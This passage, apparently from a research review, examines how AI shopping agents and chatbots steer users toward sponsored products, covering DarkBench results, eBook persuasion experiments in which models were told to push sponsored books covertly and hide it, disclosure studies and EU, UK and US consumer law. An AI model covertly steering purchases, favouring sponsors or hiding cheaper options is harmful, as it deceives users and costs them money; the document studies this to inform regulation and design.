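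A more serious problem is that investigators may have no interface to inspect. Mathur and colleagues could study thousands of sites because a dark pattern on a web page usually includes text that software can collect and people can read. Nagging and obstruction would also show up in an agent's transcripts, but an option the agent never mentioned would not, so an investigator would need to know what else the agent had found.

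There may also be no designer in the usual sense. Somebody decided to tick the box on the website, but an agent might add insurance because of its training, or because of a prompt that the deployer chose by trial and error. Perhaps nobody intended the harm, but the definition from Mathur and colleagues still covers these cases because it concerns who benefits and what users would otherwise decide.

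An agent can also protect its user from other companies' dark patterns. It could untick boxes, read the small print and wait through countdown screens without getting tired. But the agent must resist such designs itself, and the agents in the CAVEAT tests often bought inferior products when marketplaces promoted them.

### Dark patterns in language models

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for dark patterns in what models write. They wrote prompts intended to provoke six such patterns and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three models, in some cases the same ones being tested, then judged whether each reply contained the pattern.

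| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 79% | 52–94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 41–97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content on request | 55% | 15–86% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 1–76% |
| Brand bias | Favouring its developer's products | 29% | 1–64% |
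| Sycophancy | Reinforcing a user's false beliefs | 13% | 1–32% |

The overall average rate was 48%, with individual models ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Models from the same developer tended to have similar rates.

Most of this has little to do with filling gaps in a request. Here, "sneaking" means that a model altered an opinion it was supposed to tidy up, which is different from the florist's greeting card example. Some of the prompts also invite the behaviour being measured. In one, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to says they could use a friend, and a warm reply may count as user retention.

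Brand bias is the category closest to a commercial conflict of interest. A request for the best available chatbot leaves open what "best" means, and the developer gains if the model recommends the developer's own product. GPT-4 showed the bias in 64% of its replies and Mistral 7B in 1%. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are explicitly designed to favour their developers' products, but the benchmark cannot establish that. A model might favour its developer because its training data contained more about that company, or because the product was among the best at the time.

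The judge models' labels were also uncertain. When people labelled a sample of the same replies, they agreed with the judge models 79% to 88% of the time on brand bias and 72% to 78% on sneaking. After correcting for chance, agreement was only moderate for both. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests used no system prompts or tools. The results show that models can produce these patterns without a deployer asking for them, but they are weak evidence of how current shopping agents behave.

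### Telling a helpful default from an exploitative one

A deployer accused of exploiting defaults can fairly reply that its agent has to assume something. If the agent doesn't add a checked bag, no bag is the default, and a traveller with a large suitcase may pay more at the airport. Asking her about every detail would defeat the purpose of having an agent. So a default doesn't prove exploitation, even if the deployer earns money from it, since a useful extra can also pay a commission.

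A better test is what informed users choose when nothing is preselected. Strahilevitz lists "unpopular defaults" among the dark patterns. Automatic enrolment in the data protection plan from his first experiment would be one, because only 11% of the control group accepted the plan when given a plain choice. A deployer could show a random sample of travellers the insurance and its price, with "yes" and "no" equally prominent. Adding the insurance by default would be defensible if 70% bought it, but not if 10% did.

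Popularity is a limited test of a default. A default that suits 70% of travellers is wrong for the other 30%, and an agent that knows a traveller already has annual insurance should not add more just because most people want it. Users may also have no settled preference about unfamiliar products, and then their answers will depend on how the deployer explains the options.

Another test is whether the default changes when the revenue does. In the headphones example, an agent that cannot ask the user must choose between pair A, with a commission of 6, and pair B, with a commission of 27. At a profit weight of 0.5, it buys B because the extra commission of 21 counts for 10.5, which is more than A's advantage of 7.5 for the average user. If a tester lowers B's commission to 6, the agent buys A. Nothing has changed for the user, so revenue must have caused the original choice. An agent with a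 profit weight of zero buys A both times.

The tester should also try removing the sponsorship. The models that Wu and colleagues tested favoured sponsors almost regardless of the commission rate, so a test that varied only the rate could miss the effect. Both versions require access to the deployer's system. Outsiders can check whether an agent's defaults changed when a commercial deal began, but this is weaker evidence because prices and products may have changed at the same time.

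Strahilevitz proposes a symmetry principle, under which refusing an offer should be no harder than accepting it. If a company asks "Are you sure?" when people decline, it should ask the same when they accept. He allows exceptions for options that few people want, so an agent would not have to describe every bad flight in detail. But a user who can add insurance with one word should be able to remove it with one word, and the agent should describe a cheaper flight that many travellers would prefer as clearly as the sponsored one.

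Finally, a deployer can check whether users know what they bought, for example by asking a sample of travellers the next day which extras were on their tickets. If half of those with insurance didn't know they had it, the deployer can't infer that they wanted it from their failure to remove it. Complaints are a poor substitute, because the mild designs in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments hardly affected people's mood.

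Disclosure helps, and *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosure of the designer's intent among the features that affect a default's legitimacy. But experiments mostly find that defaults work about as well when people know about them. A traveller may read that the insurer pays a commission and still leave the insurance selected, so a disclosed default should still have to pass the other tests.

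The tests work best at the extremes. If most informed travellers would choose the insurance, and the agent adds it even when it pays no commission, the default is probably there for their benefit. If few would choose it, and the agent stops adding it once the commission disappears, the deployer is steering them. The tests work less well when about half of travellers would choose the insurance and the commission only tips a close decision. Each traveller loses little, and few would have reason to complain, but a deployer with millions of users could earn a lot from these decisions.

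## Whether users notice and resist steering by an agent

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often people accept sponsored recommendations, using two preregistered experiments with 2,012 participants.

### Choosing an eBook with a chatbot

The participants were adults in the United States who read eBooks at least one or two days a week. Each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. A random fifth of the books they saw were sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235b. The assistant showed five books per search, one of them sponsored, and participants could swipe through them.

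In the search condition, sponsored books came first on each page. In the placement condition, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but showed all five books with their ordinary catalogue descriptions. In the persuasion condition, the system prompt instructed the model to push participants strongly toward the sponsored book and never to reveal this.

The second experiment varied how open the persuasion was. In the labelled condition, participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and the sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label. In the hidden condition, the model was instructed to avoid suspicion and to describe all the books at similar length.

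| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Placement in chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

The sponsored books were selected at random, so about 20% of participants would have chosen one without any promotion. Putting sponsored books first in the search results made no clear difference. Moving from search to chat added 4 points, within the margin of error. Persuasion raised the rate to 41 points above chance, so roughly half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book picked a sponsored one. The five models did not differ significantly.

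The instruction was much stronger than the suggestions in the flight experiments. It also told the models that participants had consented to being deceived, which may have made the models more likely to comply. The 61% figure therefore indicates what a determined deployer could achieve with a prompt, but it is only weak evidence of how existing shopping assistants behave.

Salvi and colleagues classified the persuasion techniques the chatbots used in 1,207 conversations. The chatbots nearly always praised the sponsored book in glowing terms, and they often tied it to tastes the participant had mentioned. They gave the other books caveats or a single unenthusiastic line. They rarely made outright false claims. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because the models picked their own techniques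 as each conversation developed.

Descriptions were more even in the hidden condition, where sponsored books got an average of 29 more words than the others, compared with 67 more in the ordinary persuasion condition. Such differences in wording and technique statistically account for over 90% of the drop from 61% to 41%. Requiring agents to describe rival products as fully as sponsored ones would therefore probably weaken steering, but it might not end it, since the rate under hidden persuasion was still about 21 points above chance.

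### Who noticed

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as favoured that were actually sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero, and they accounted for most of the low scores. Among those in the persuasion condition who did report bias, accuracy was 80%.

Some reports of bias were probably guesses. About 11% of participants reported bias even when the chatbot only changed the order of the books, and their accuracy was not far above chance. Hidden persuasion roughly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but participants reported bias at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that 11% baseline.

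The survey asked whether participants had noticed "any bias", not whether they had noticed advertising. In the labelled condition, 60% answered no, although the researchers had warned all of them. Some may have seen the label and decided that an openly promoted book was not evidence of bias.

In an earlier experiment, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked brand names into its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, later published as *Ads that Talk Back*). It inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation, then promoted a product related to the topic. The 179 participants saw no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% noticed no ads. Participants often noticed the product mentions but didn't think of them as advertising.

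In tests with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Once they learned about the ads, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive. Both models are now old, and newer ones can probably blend ads in more smoothly. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) concludes from this work that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. The results support the claim that users can miss such ads, but ratings of a chatbot don't show what people would buy.

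### What the persuasion cost people

After choosing a book, each participant in the eBook experiments could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. More people should have taken the dollar if the chatbot had pushed them into books they didn't want. Salvi and colleagues infer that the persuasion produced genuine conviction.

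However, the test would miss many kinds of harm. It shows whether someone values a book at more than $1, but not whether she would have valued another one more. Participants also hadn't read the books yet, and an enthusiastic description can raise expectations without improving the book. The estimate is also imprecise, since persuasion could have lowered the share who kept their book by about 5 percentage points or raised it by 14, compared with search.

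Random sponsorship also made a large loss unlikely. The sponsored book matched the participant's request about as well as the other four and cost about the same on average. In a real market, a company that pays for promotion may be selling something more expensive or worse, or something unusually relevant, since some ad auctions favour relevant products. The harm could therefore be larger or smaller than in the experiment.

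Participants paid nothing for their books, so they had no financial reason to resist. People spending hundreds of dollars would probably check more carefully, but they would also lose more each time an agent succeeded in steering them. Suppose an agent promotes a flight that costs $750 more than an equivalent one, roughly the gap in the flight experiments. If persuasion worked only a tenth as well as it did with books, about 4 in 100 travellers would switch, and the average loss across all 100 would still be $30. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has repeated the experiment with expensive goods.

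Salvi and colleagues then revealed the purpose of the study and which books had been sponsored, and let participants reconsider. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion condition, 3 points in the placement condition and 1 point (not significant) in the search condition. In the persuasion condition, 26 people switched to the dollar and 5 switched back to the book. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. They already knew which books were sponsored, so they were probably reacting to learning that the chatbot had been trying to manipulate them.

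### Which disclosures work

The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without labels and 55.5% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may still have a useful effect. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 points. This comparison is also less reliable than the others because the labelled and unlabelled groups came from separate experiments, run about two weeks apart. That more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a label is better supported than any effect of the labels.

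Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label showed that the product was sponsored but did not help people recognise the chatbot's arguments as sales talk. The models had also learned to counter the label in some conversations by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

An experiment on political persuasion supports the idea that people need to know what a chatbot is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without disclosure, the conversation moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, the shift was 13.1 points, which was not a meaningful difference. The label added little information because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

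A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Their views moved by 6.3 points, about half as much. The experiment can't separate the effects of these details, and their combined effect might fade as people get used to such notices. Participants also had to continue for at least two rounds, whereas a real user could leave.

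The shopping equivalent would be a notice that the assistant has instructions to recommend one airline and play down the others. Nobody has shown that such a notice would work as well for purchases as for politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that people judged the campaign's methods more harshly after the fuller disclosure, which gives a deployer a reason not to disclose that much voluntarily.

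More explicit warnings don't always reduce influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about chatbots that tend to flatter and agree with their users. The warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but had limited effect on how susceptible they were to its advice. One possible reason the results differ is that these warnings described a general tendency, while the political disclosure told people exactly what to watch for in the upcoming conversation.

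Labels also affect where people want ads to appear. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 students and researchers compared versions of the same answer with an ad in one of four positions. They disliked ads at the front, labeled or not. They preferred unlabeled ads late in the answer and labeled ads after it. They also said they would be most likely to click on an ad at the end.

That is good news for a deployer willing to label its ads, since the position readers preferred is also the one they said they would be most likely to click. But the study didn't measure actual clicks. The annotators also compared positions within each labelling condition, so the results don't show whether they preferred labelled ads to unlabelled ones. All the versions kept the underlying answer the same, so the study provides little evidence about a sponsor that changes the recommendation itself.

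A company can't reliably replace human judges with models in such tests. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the two versions, even the most consistent of eight leading models changed about a quarter of its judgements.

### When the user never sees the alternatives

People in the eBook experiments made the final choice themselves, with the unsponsored books on the same screen. In the persuasion condition, 39% chose an unsponsored book. An agent that buys without consulting the user takes away her chance to choose a different product before the purchase. It doesn't have to persuade her, because the purchase stands unless she reverses it.

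The user also loses the main clue that something is wrong. A participant who saw one glowing description beside four dull ones could become suspicious, but a user who sees only a confirmation for a single ticket has nothing to compare it with. If the receipt carried a sponsorship label, she would see it only after the agent had paid.

Sellers may also gain more from paid placement when an agent chooses the product. The order of the books had little effect on people, whereas position strongly affected shopping agents' choices in the model-only tests. The comparison is rough because the products and page layouts differed.

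The closest evidence on delegation comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which 22 people completed eight web tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. The websites contained 16 types of dark pattern. Participants avoided 10 types more often when supervising than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. Avoidance of harmful defaults, for example, rose from 33% to 80%, but at most about a dozen people faced each type in each condition.

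Supervision helped partly because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, even if they hadn't recognised the trick. They also focused less on anything outside the agent's chosen path. One participant said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Another assumed that the agent had picked the cheapest item, but had no way to tell from the recording.

The manipulation in that study came from the websites, and the agent had no sponsor. An agent that steers for its deployer could still search the right shop, choose a plausible product and ask for confirmation, as the user expects, so it might never trigger the suspicion that protected these participants. But several of them wanted to make spending decisions themselves or see a few options first, and people who feel that way may never delegate a purchase completely.

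No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond when a deployer's own agent steers a purchase they have fully delegated. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) gives shopping agents authority to complete a purchase, but it examines when they should stop for confirmation. Li used simulated shoppers and warns that they are not reliable substitutes for people. In a direct test, agents would buy real products for participants, with a commission influencing only some of the agents. Researchers would later show a random half of the buyers what their agent had rejected. If that half returned more products, it would suggest that the others were satisfied partly because they hadn't seen the alternatives.

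## Consumer law on default choices and paid recommendations

Most consumer law predates AI agents, but it applies to the companies that run them. To see how much of the problem it covers, suppose a traveller asks an agent for "a flight to Mumbai". The agent buys a $900 ticket from a partner airline that pays the deployer a commission, although a comparable flight costs $650. It also adds $40 of travel insurance and mentions neither the commission nor the cheaper flight. The prices are the same whether she leaves from Frankfurt, London or New York.

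She has paid $290 more than she needed to. The law protects the $40 she spent on insurance much better than the extra $250 she paid for the fare.

### The added insurance

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered almost the same kind of insurance in *ebookers.com Deutschland GmbH v Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände* (2012). The defendant, an online travel agency, automatically included cancellation cover in its running total. A notice at the bottom of the page explained how to remove the cover. Customers paid ebookers a single sum, and ebookers passed the premium on to an independent insurer.

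EU rules on air fares require sellers to offer optional extras on an opt-in basis. ebookers argued that this did not cover extras from an outside insurer. The court disagreed, because companies could otherwise avoid the rule by having someone else supply the extra. The rule covers an extra if the seller offers it while the customer is booking a flight. It applies to flights from EU airports, so it protects the traveller if she leaves from Frankfurt.

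The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), known as the Consumer Rights Directive, sets a more general rule that covers most other purchases. Article 22 requires a trader to get the buyer's express consent to any payment beyond the main price before the contract binds her. If the trader infers her consent from a default that she had to reject to avoid the payment, she can claim the money back.

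The directive originally excluded contracts for financial services, including insurance. The European Union's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) extends Article 22 to insurance sold at a distance from 19 June 2026, but the earlier directive's other protections still apply unevenly across the traveller's purchase.

| Rule in the Consumer Rights Directive | Flight | Travel insurance |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer must expressly consent to extra charges | Yes | Yes |
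| The buyer must acknowledge, when ordering, that she has to pay | Yes | No |
| An online marketplace must explain how it ranks offers | No | Yes |
| The trader may not use a manipulative interface | No | Yes |
| The buyer can cancel within 14 days without a reason | No | Not for travel policies of less than a month |

Under the rule in the last row, she cannot cancel the flight or a short insurance policy just because she has changed her mind. She can get a refund for the insurance only if she shows that she never agreed to it.

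### Consent when an agent does the buying

A deployer whose agent silently books a paid option probably still has to refund the buyer under Article 22, even though the refund rule describes a default that the buyer has to reject and she was given nothing to reject. The article still requires her express consent, and it would be strange if a company could keep the money by hiding the option completely. Under Article 27 of the directive, she also owes nothing if a company supplies something she did not ask for, and her silence does not count as consent.

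A deployer's better argument is that the agent consented on the user's behalf. The user authorised it to arrange the trip, and agency law lets an assistant fill in what the instructions leave out. This argument is weak if the deployer sells the insurance itself, as ebookers did, because the seller would be supplying its own customer's consent. It is stronger if the agent works for the user and buys from an unconnected website.

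A user who saves the advance instruction "always insure my trips" has probably given express consent, at least if she knows roughly what the insurance costs. A clause in the terms of service that lets the agent add "useful extras" probably isn't enough, because Article 22 requires consent to the payment itself. No published ruling on the article appears to involve an AI agent.

The rule about acknowledging payment may protect a traveller more than Article 22 does. The seller must show her the main features and total price of the flight immediately before she orders, and she must explicitly acknowledge that the order obliges her to pay. If the seller doesn't get this acknowledgement, the contract does not bind her. A deployer that sells tickets itself and books one without asking her could therefore lose the whole $900 sale.

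The rule is less useful when the agent places an order on an airline's website, because the agent presses the airline's correctly labelled payment button for the traveller. Whether that counts as her own acknowledgement depends on how much authority she gave the agent. A deployer can also follow the rule and still steer her. She could see the $900 price and approve the purchase without knowing about the $650 flight.

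The UK adopted its version of Article 22 while it was an EU member. Under regulation 40 of the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, a buyer does not give express consent by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked. The regulations exclude insurance contracts, but the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers, separately bans opt-out selling of add-on cover. The London traveller therefore has much the same protection as the one in Frankfurt.

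### US law on unclear consent and renewals

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it has a similar rule for flights. Since 2011, Department of Transportation rules have required airlines and ticket agents to get a customer's active agreement before adding an optional service to a purchase. A deployer that sells or arranges air travel is probably a ticket agent under the broad statutory definition. If so, it cannot add the $40 by default in New York either.

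For other online purchases, the main federal statute is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. It covers "negative options", in which a seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. The seller must clearly disclose all important terms before it takes the customer's billing information, get her express informed consent before it charges her, and give her a simple way to stop recurring charges. The definition also covers a one-time extra that the seller adds unless the customer objects, though regulators mostly use the statute against subscriptions.

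The largest case under this statute involved Amazon Prime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023. It alleged that Amazon had deliberately made Prime hard to cancel and had enrolled people without their clear consent. For example, some purchase buttons did not make clear that pressing them would also start a subscription. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms.

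Amazon settled in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million customers had been affected. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the terms during enrolment and make cancellation as easy as signing up.

The case is a close guide for an agent that sells subscriptions. Suppose the traveller's $40 policy were an annual plan that renews, and the agent wrote only "Your trip is booked and protected". Her approval of the trip would be poor evidence that she had agreed to pay every year. The required order of events is also hard for agents to follow, because they often have a user's card on file before any offer comes up. A cautious deployer would still show her the terms and get a separate "yes" each time.

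The FTC tried to go further in 2024 with a "click-to-cancel" rule for almost all negative options. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required step in making it. The 2010 statute remained in force.

### The hidden commission in EU law

Getting back any of the $250 is harder. The traveller agreed to buy a flight, and the agent bought one. Her complaint is that money influenced which flight it chose.

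The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unlawful, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that they changed anyone's purchase. *Directive (EU) 2019/2161 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) added undisclosed paid ranking to that list. A company that answers an online search query must clearly disclose any paid advertising in the results and any payment made specifically for a higher position. The Dutch consumer authority (ACM) confirms in its *Rules regarding the ranking of search results* that hiding such a payment is misleading in all circumstances.

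According to the explanatory notes to the 2019 directive, payment for ranking can be indirect, such as an "increased commission per transaction" that specifically leads to a higher position. Ordinary fees for listing products or joining a service do not count.

If most airlines pay the deployer 5% of the fare and the partner pays 15% in return for preference, the deployer earns $135 on the $900 ticket and $32.50 on the cheaper one. It then has to disclose the partner's payment if its agent presents search results. If every airline pays 5%, the deployer still has a reason to favour the more expensive ticket, which earns it $45 rather than $32.50. But no airline has paid specifically for a better position, so the ban may not apply.

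The 2019 directive also requires companies that let people search across sellers to explain the main factors in their rankings and the relative importance of each. Its preamble mentions travel as an example. Another EU law places a similar duty on search engines. Companies don't have to reveal their algorithms or tailor the explanation to each query, so a company could comply by listing price, journey time and commercial partnerships in order of importance. This traveller would still not learn that her partner flight cost $250 more.

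A deployer may also have trouble explaining accurately how it ranks options. A company that ranks flights with a formula can look up the weight given to price, but one that uses a language model has to test how the model ranks them, because models in the flight experiments did not always follow instructions about whose interests to serve.

### Whether a single answer is a ranking

Disclosure rules written for lists of results may not fit an agent that gives one answer. *Article 3 Amendments to Directive 2005/29/EC*, which contains the 2019 changes, defines ranking as the "relative prominence given to products" by the trader, whatever technology the trader uses, but doesn't address cases where only one result is shown.

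Another EU law, the *Digital Markets Act* (2022), has a similar definition of ranking, but it explicitly includes virtual assistants and applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated". A deployer could argue that EU lawmakers knew how to include single answers and chose to do so only in the 2022 law. It could also argue that a product can't be "relatively" prominent unless the customer sees at least two products.

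The opposite reading seems stronger. The partner flight was more prominent than the flights the agent found but left out. If omitted flights don't count, a company could escape its duty to disclose payments by showing customers less. The court in *ebookers* rejected a reading of the air-fare rule partly because it would have made the rule easy to evade. Legislators may also have added the extra words in the Digital Markets Act only to remove doubt.

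A company could also object that "book me a flight" is an order, not a search query. The amended directive elsewhere describes a query as "a keyword, phrase or other input", which is broad enough to include a request to an agent. An agent that buys the ticket immediately is a harder case. It searches but never shows the traveller any results, so a ban on how companies present results may not apply.

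She could then turn to the directive's older, general ban on misleading omissions, which covers information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. Nolteernsting (2025), in *The European Regulatory Framework of Ranking Transparency on Platform Markets*, describes how German courts used such general rules against hidden payments before the 2019 changes. In 2017, Germany's Federal Supreme Court held that a price-comparison site had to disclose that it compared only sellers that had a commission agreement with it. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that searches only its partners' flights, regardless of how many it presents.

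Nolteernsting argues that people expect a ranking to be independent and based on relevance, so a payment that influences it contradicts their expectation. That expectation is probably even stronger when people ask an agent to choose for them. But a regulator has to prove more under the general ban than under the list of banned practices, because the missing information has to matter to an average buyer's decision.

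EU law is much less demanding about disclosing the cheaper flight. Sellers generally don't have to mention their competitors, and no specific rule makes them tell customers about a lower price elsewhere. The deployer's own promises could change this. If it advertises an agent that "finds you the best fare", and the agent passes over a comparable flight for $650, the advertisement is misleading. If it promises only to "help you book", a regulator would find it much harder to show that the promise is false.

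Compliance has been poor even on ordinary websites. Nolteernsting cites a 2023 European Commission evaluation that found most platforms did not sufficiently meet ranking transparency requirements. According to a June 2024 Agence Europe article, a Commission report on the 2019 consumer rules still found shortcomings in the transparency of search results.

### Deception in US law

US law has no exact counterpart to the EU's list of banned practices. The FTC usually has to show deception, using a three-part test from its 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, judged from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

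An agent that favours a commission-paying airline without telling the user probably meets the test if it appears to choose on the user's behalf, because a reasonable traveller would want to know about the commission before relying on the recommendation. The deployer's best reply is that travellers already expect travel companies to earn commission. That may be true of a familiar booking site, but a general assistant that says "this is the best flight for you" encourages people to believe it has compared the flights on their merits.

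The FTC's case against LendEDU involved the same kind of harm on an ordinary website. LendEDU compared student loans and other financial products, and told visitors that its rankings were objective and unaffected by payment. The FTC alleged that it sold higher positions to companies, and that most of its positive customer reviews came from employees, friends and family. LendEDU settled in 2020 for $350,000.

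LendEDU expressly denied that money affected its rankings, which made the FTC's case easier to prove. If an agent says nothing about its independence, the FTC would have to rely on what users infer from the agent's manner and the deployer's advertising. A confident tone is weaker evidence than a false statement on a web page, but the deception test covers implied claims and omissions.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, define an endorsement as a marketing message that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. An endorser has to disclose a connection with the seller if people would not expect it and it might affect how much they trust the endorsement. A recommendation from an apparently independent assistant fits this description, but one from an airline's own chatbot doesn't, since everyone expects the chatbot to favour the airline. The guides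 explain how the FTC interprets the law, but breaching them is not an offence in itself.

In 2013, US FTC staff wrote to search engine companies that an assistant that reads results aloud should also read out a disclosure of any advertising. A 2016 Department of Transportation rule requires companies that display several airlines' flights together to disclose if an airline's identity affects the order. The rule more clearly covers an agent that shows three flights than one that buys the partner's flight without showing any. The word "ranking" creates much the same uncertainty in the EU.

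The eBook experiments showed that a disclosure may do little to change what people buy, so an agent that displays "paid partner" beside the $900 flight may satisfy the FTC and still sell many of those tickets.

### When the design itself is unlawful

Some laws regulate manipulative design directly, so a regulator doesn't have to identify a false statement or missing fact. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or operating interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This wording seems to cover an agent that hides cheaper flights.

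Two limits make Article 25 much less useful here. First, it does not apply to practices already covered by EU data protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The Directive covers most ways of influencing what a consumer buys, so Article 25 applies to little of the Mumbai purchase. Second, the article applies only to online platforms, which store information from their users and spread it to the public, and it exempts small companies. A marketplace where many airlines list fares may be a platform, but an agent that answers one person privately may not be.

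The boundary matters for the largest chatbots. Early in 2026, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reported that ChatGPT had reached 120 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission was moving towards a formal designation. It was unclear how ChatGPT would fit the law's categories, because it is not strictly a search platform. Designation would make ChatGPT subject to Article 25, but that provision's exception for commercial practices would still apply.

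EU rules on distance sales of insurance and other financial services now contain similar wording without that exception. According to the notes in the Council of the EU's text, a dark pattern can distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". This helps where a deployer has found a profitable prompt by trial and error, without anyone meaning to mislead. These rules strengthen the Mumbai traveller's claim about the $40 policy but not the claim about the fare.

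In the US, the FTC can also prohibit unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A small loss can count as substantial if it affects many people. In 2022 the FTC used this power against Epic Games, alleging that a confusing button layout in *Fortnite* let players run up charges with a single press. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds.

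Adding the insurance easily meets this test if the traveller never saw it, but it is harder to show that the choice of fare does. Losing $250 is a substantial injury, and she could hardly avoid a loss that the agent concealed from her. The deployer could reply that commissions pay for a free service and that the partner's flight left at a better time. The first point is weak if the agent earned $135 from a choice that cost her $250, since she would have been better off paying the deployer directly. The second depends on how much the better departure time was worth to her.

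The remedies are uneven too. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to obtain refunds. But the agency can seek civil penalties for a first violation of the 2010 statute on negative options. A deployer therefore risks more by hiding a subscription than by hiding a commission, even if the commission costs users more.

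### Self-preferencing and the largest platforms

A deployer may favour its own products instead of a partner's. Article 6(5) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act prohibits this in rankings and requires fair, transparent and non-discriminatory ranking conditions. According to Recital 52, an explanatory note to the act, the rule covers voice results, single answers and any measure with an equivalent effect, so it may apply to an agent that never shows a list.

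The ban on favouring one's own products wouldn't apply to the Mumbai ticket, because the partner airline is a separate company. It would apply if the agent preferred the deployer's own brand of travel insurance over a similar policy from another company. The requirement for fair ranking conditions might also apply to the agent's preference for the partner airline, since an airline that lost its place to a paying rival could argue that the conditions were discriminatory.

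But the act applies only to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated because many businesses need them to reach customers. There were seven at the end of 2025: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft (European Commission, 2026). The obligations cover only 23 named services from these companies. The act could therefore cover an agent built into Booking's travel site, as part of a named service, but not a travel start-up's agent.

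An assistant such as ChatGPT has more than the 45 million monthly EU users usually needed for designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. It must also fit one of the act's categories of service, such as search engine or virtual assistant, as an ICLE white paper points out. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* suggests that the definition of a virtual assistant could include ChatGPT or Claude, though lawmakers had products like Alexa and Siri in mind.

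That definition requires software to provide access to other services or control connected devices. An agent that books flights on outside websites fits it better than a chatbot that only answers questions. The argument for including agents strengthens as they become able to buy things. The Commission's 2026 review of the act named AI as an enforcement priority, according to Pinsent Masons.

### The UK regulator's guidance on agents

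The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has addressed AI agents more directly than the laws above. In March 2026 it published a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, and guidance for companies. The paper warns that an agent might not be a "faithful servant", particularly if it is optimised for engagement, sales or another commercial goal. Detailed personalisation could make this worse, because each user would see different choices and find it harder to notice the agent's steering.

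The CMA considers it "likely to be unlawful" for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead people in ways that harm their economic interests. It lists steering separately from misleading, so its view could apply to a deployer that has made no false statement. This is a regulator's interpretation of general rules, and a court would have to decide how much harm and what kind of steering would make the conduct unlawful.

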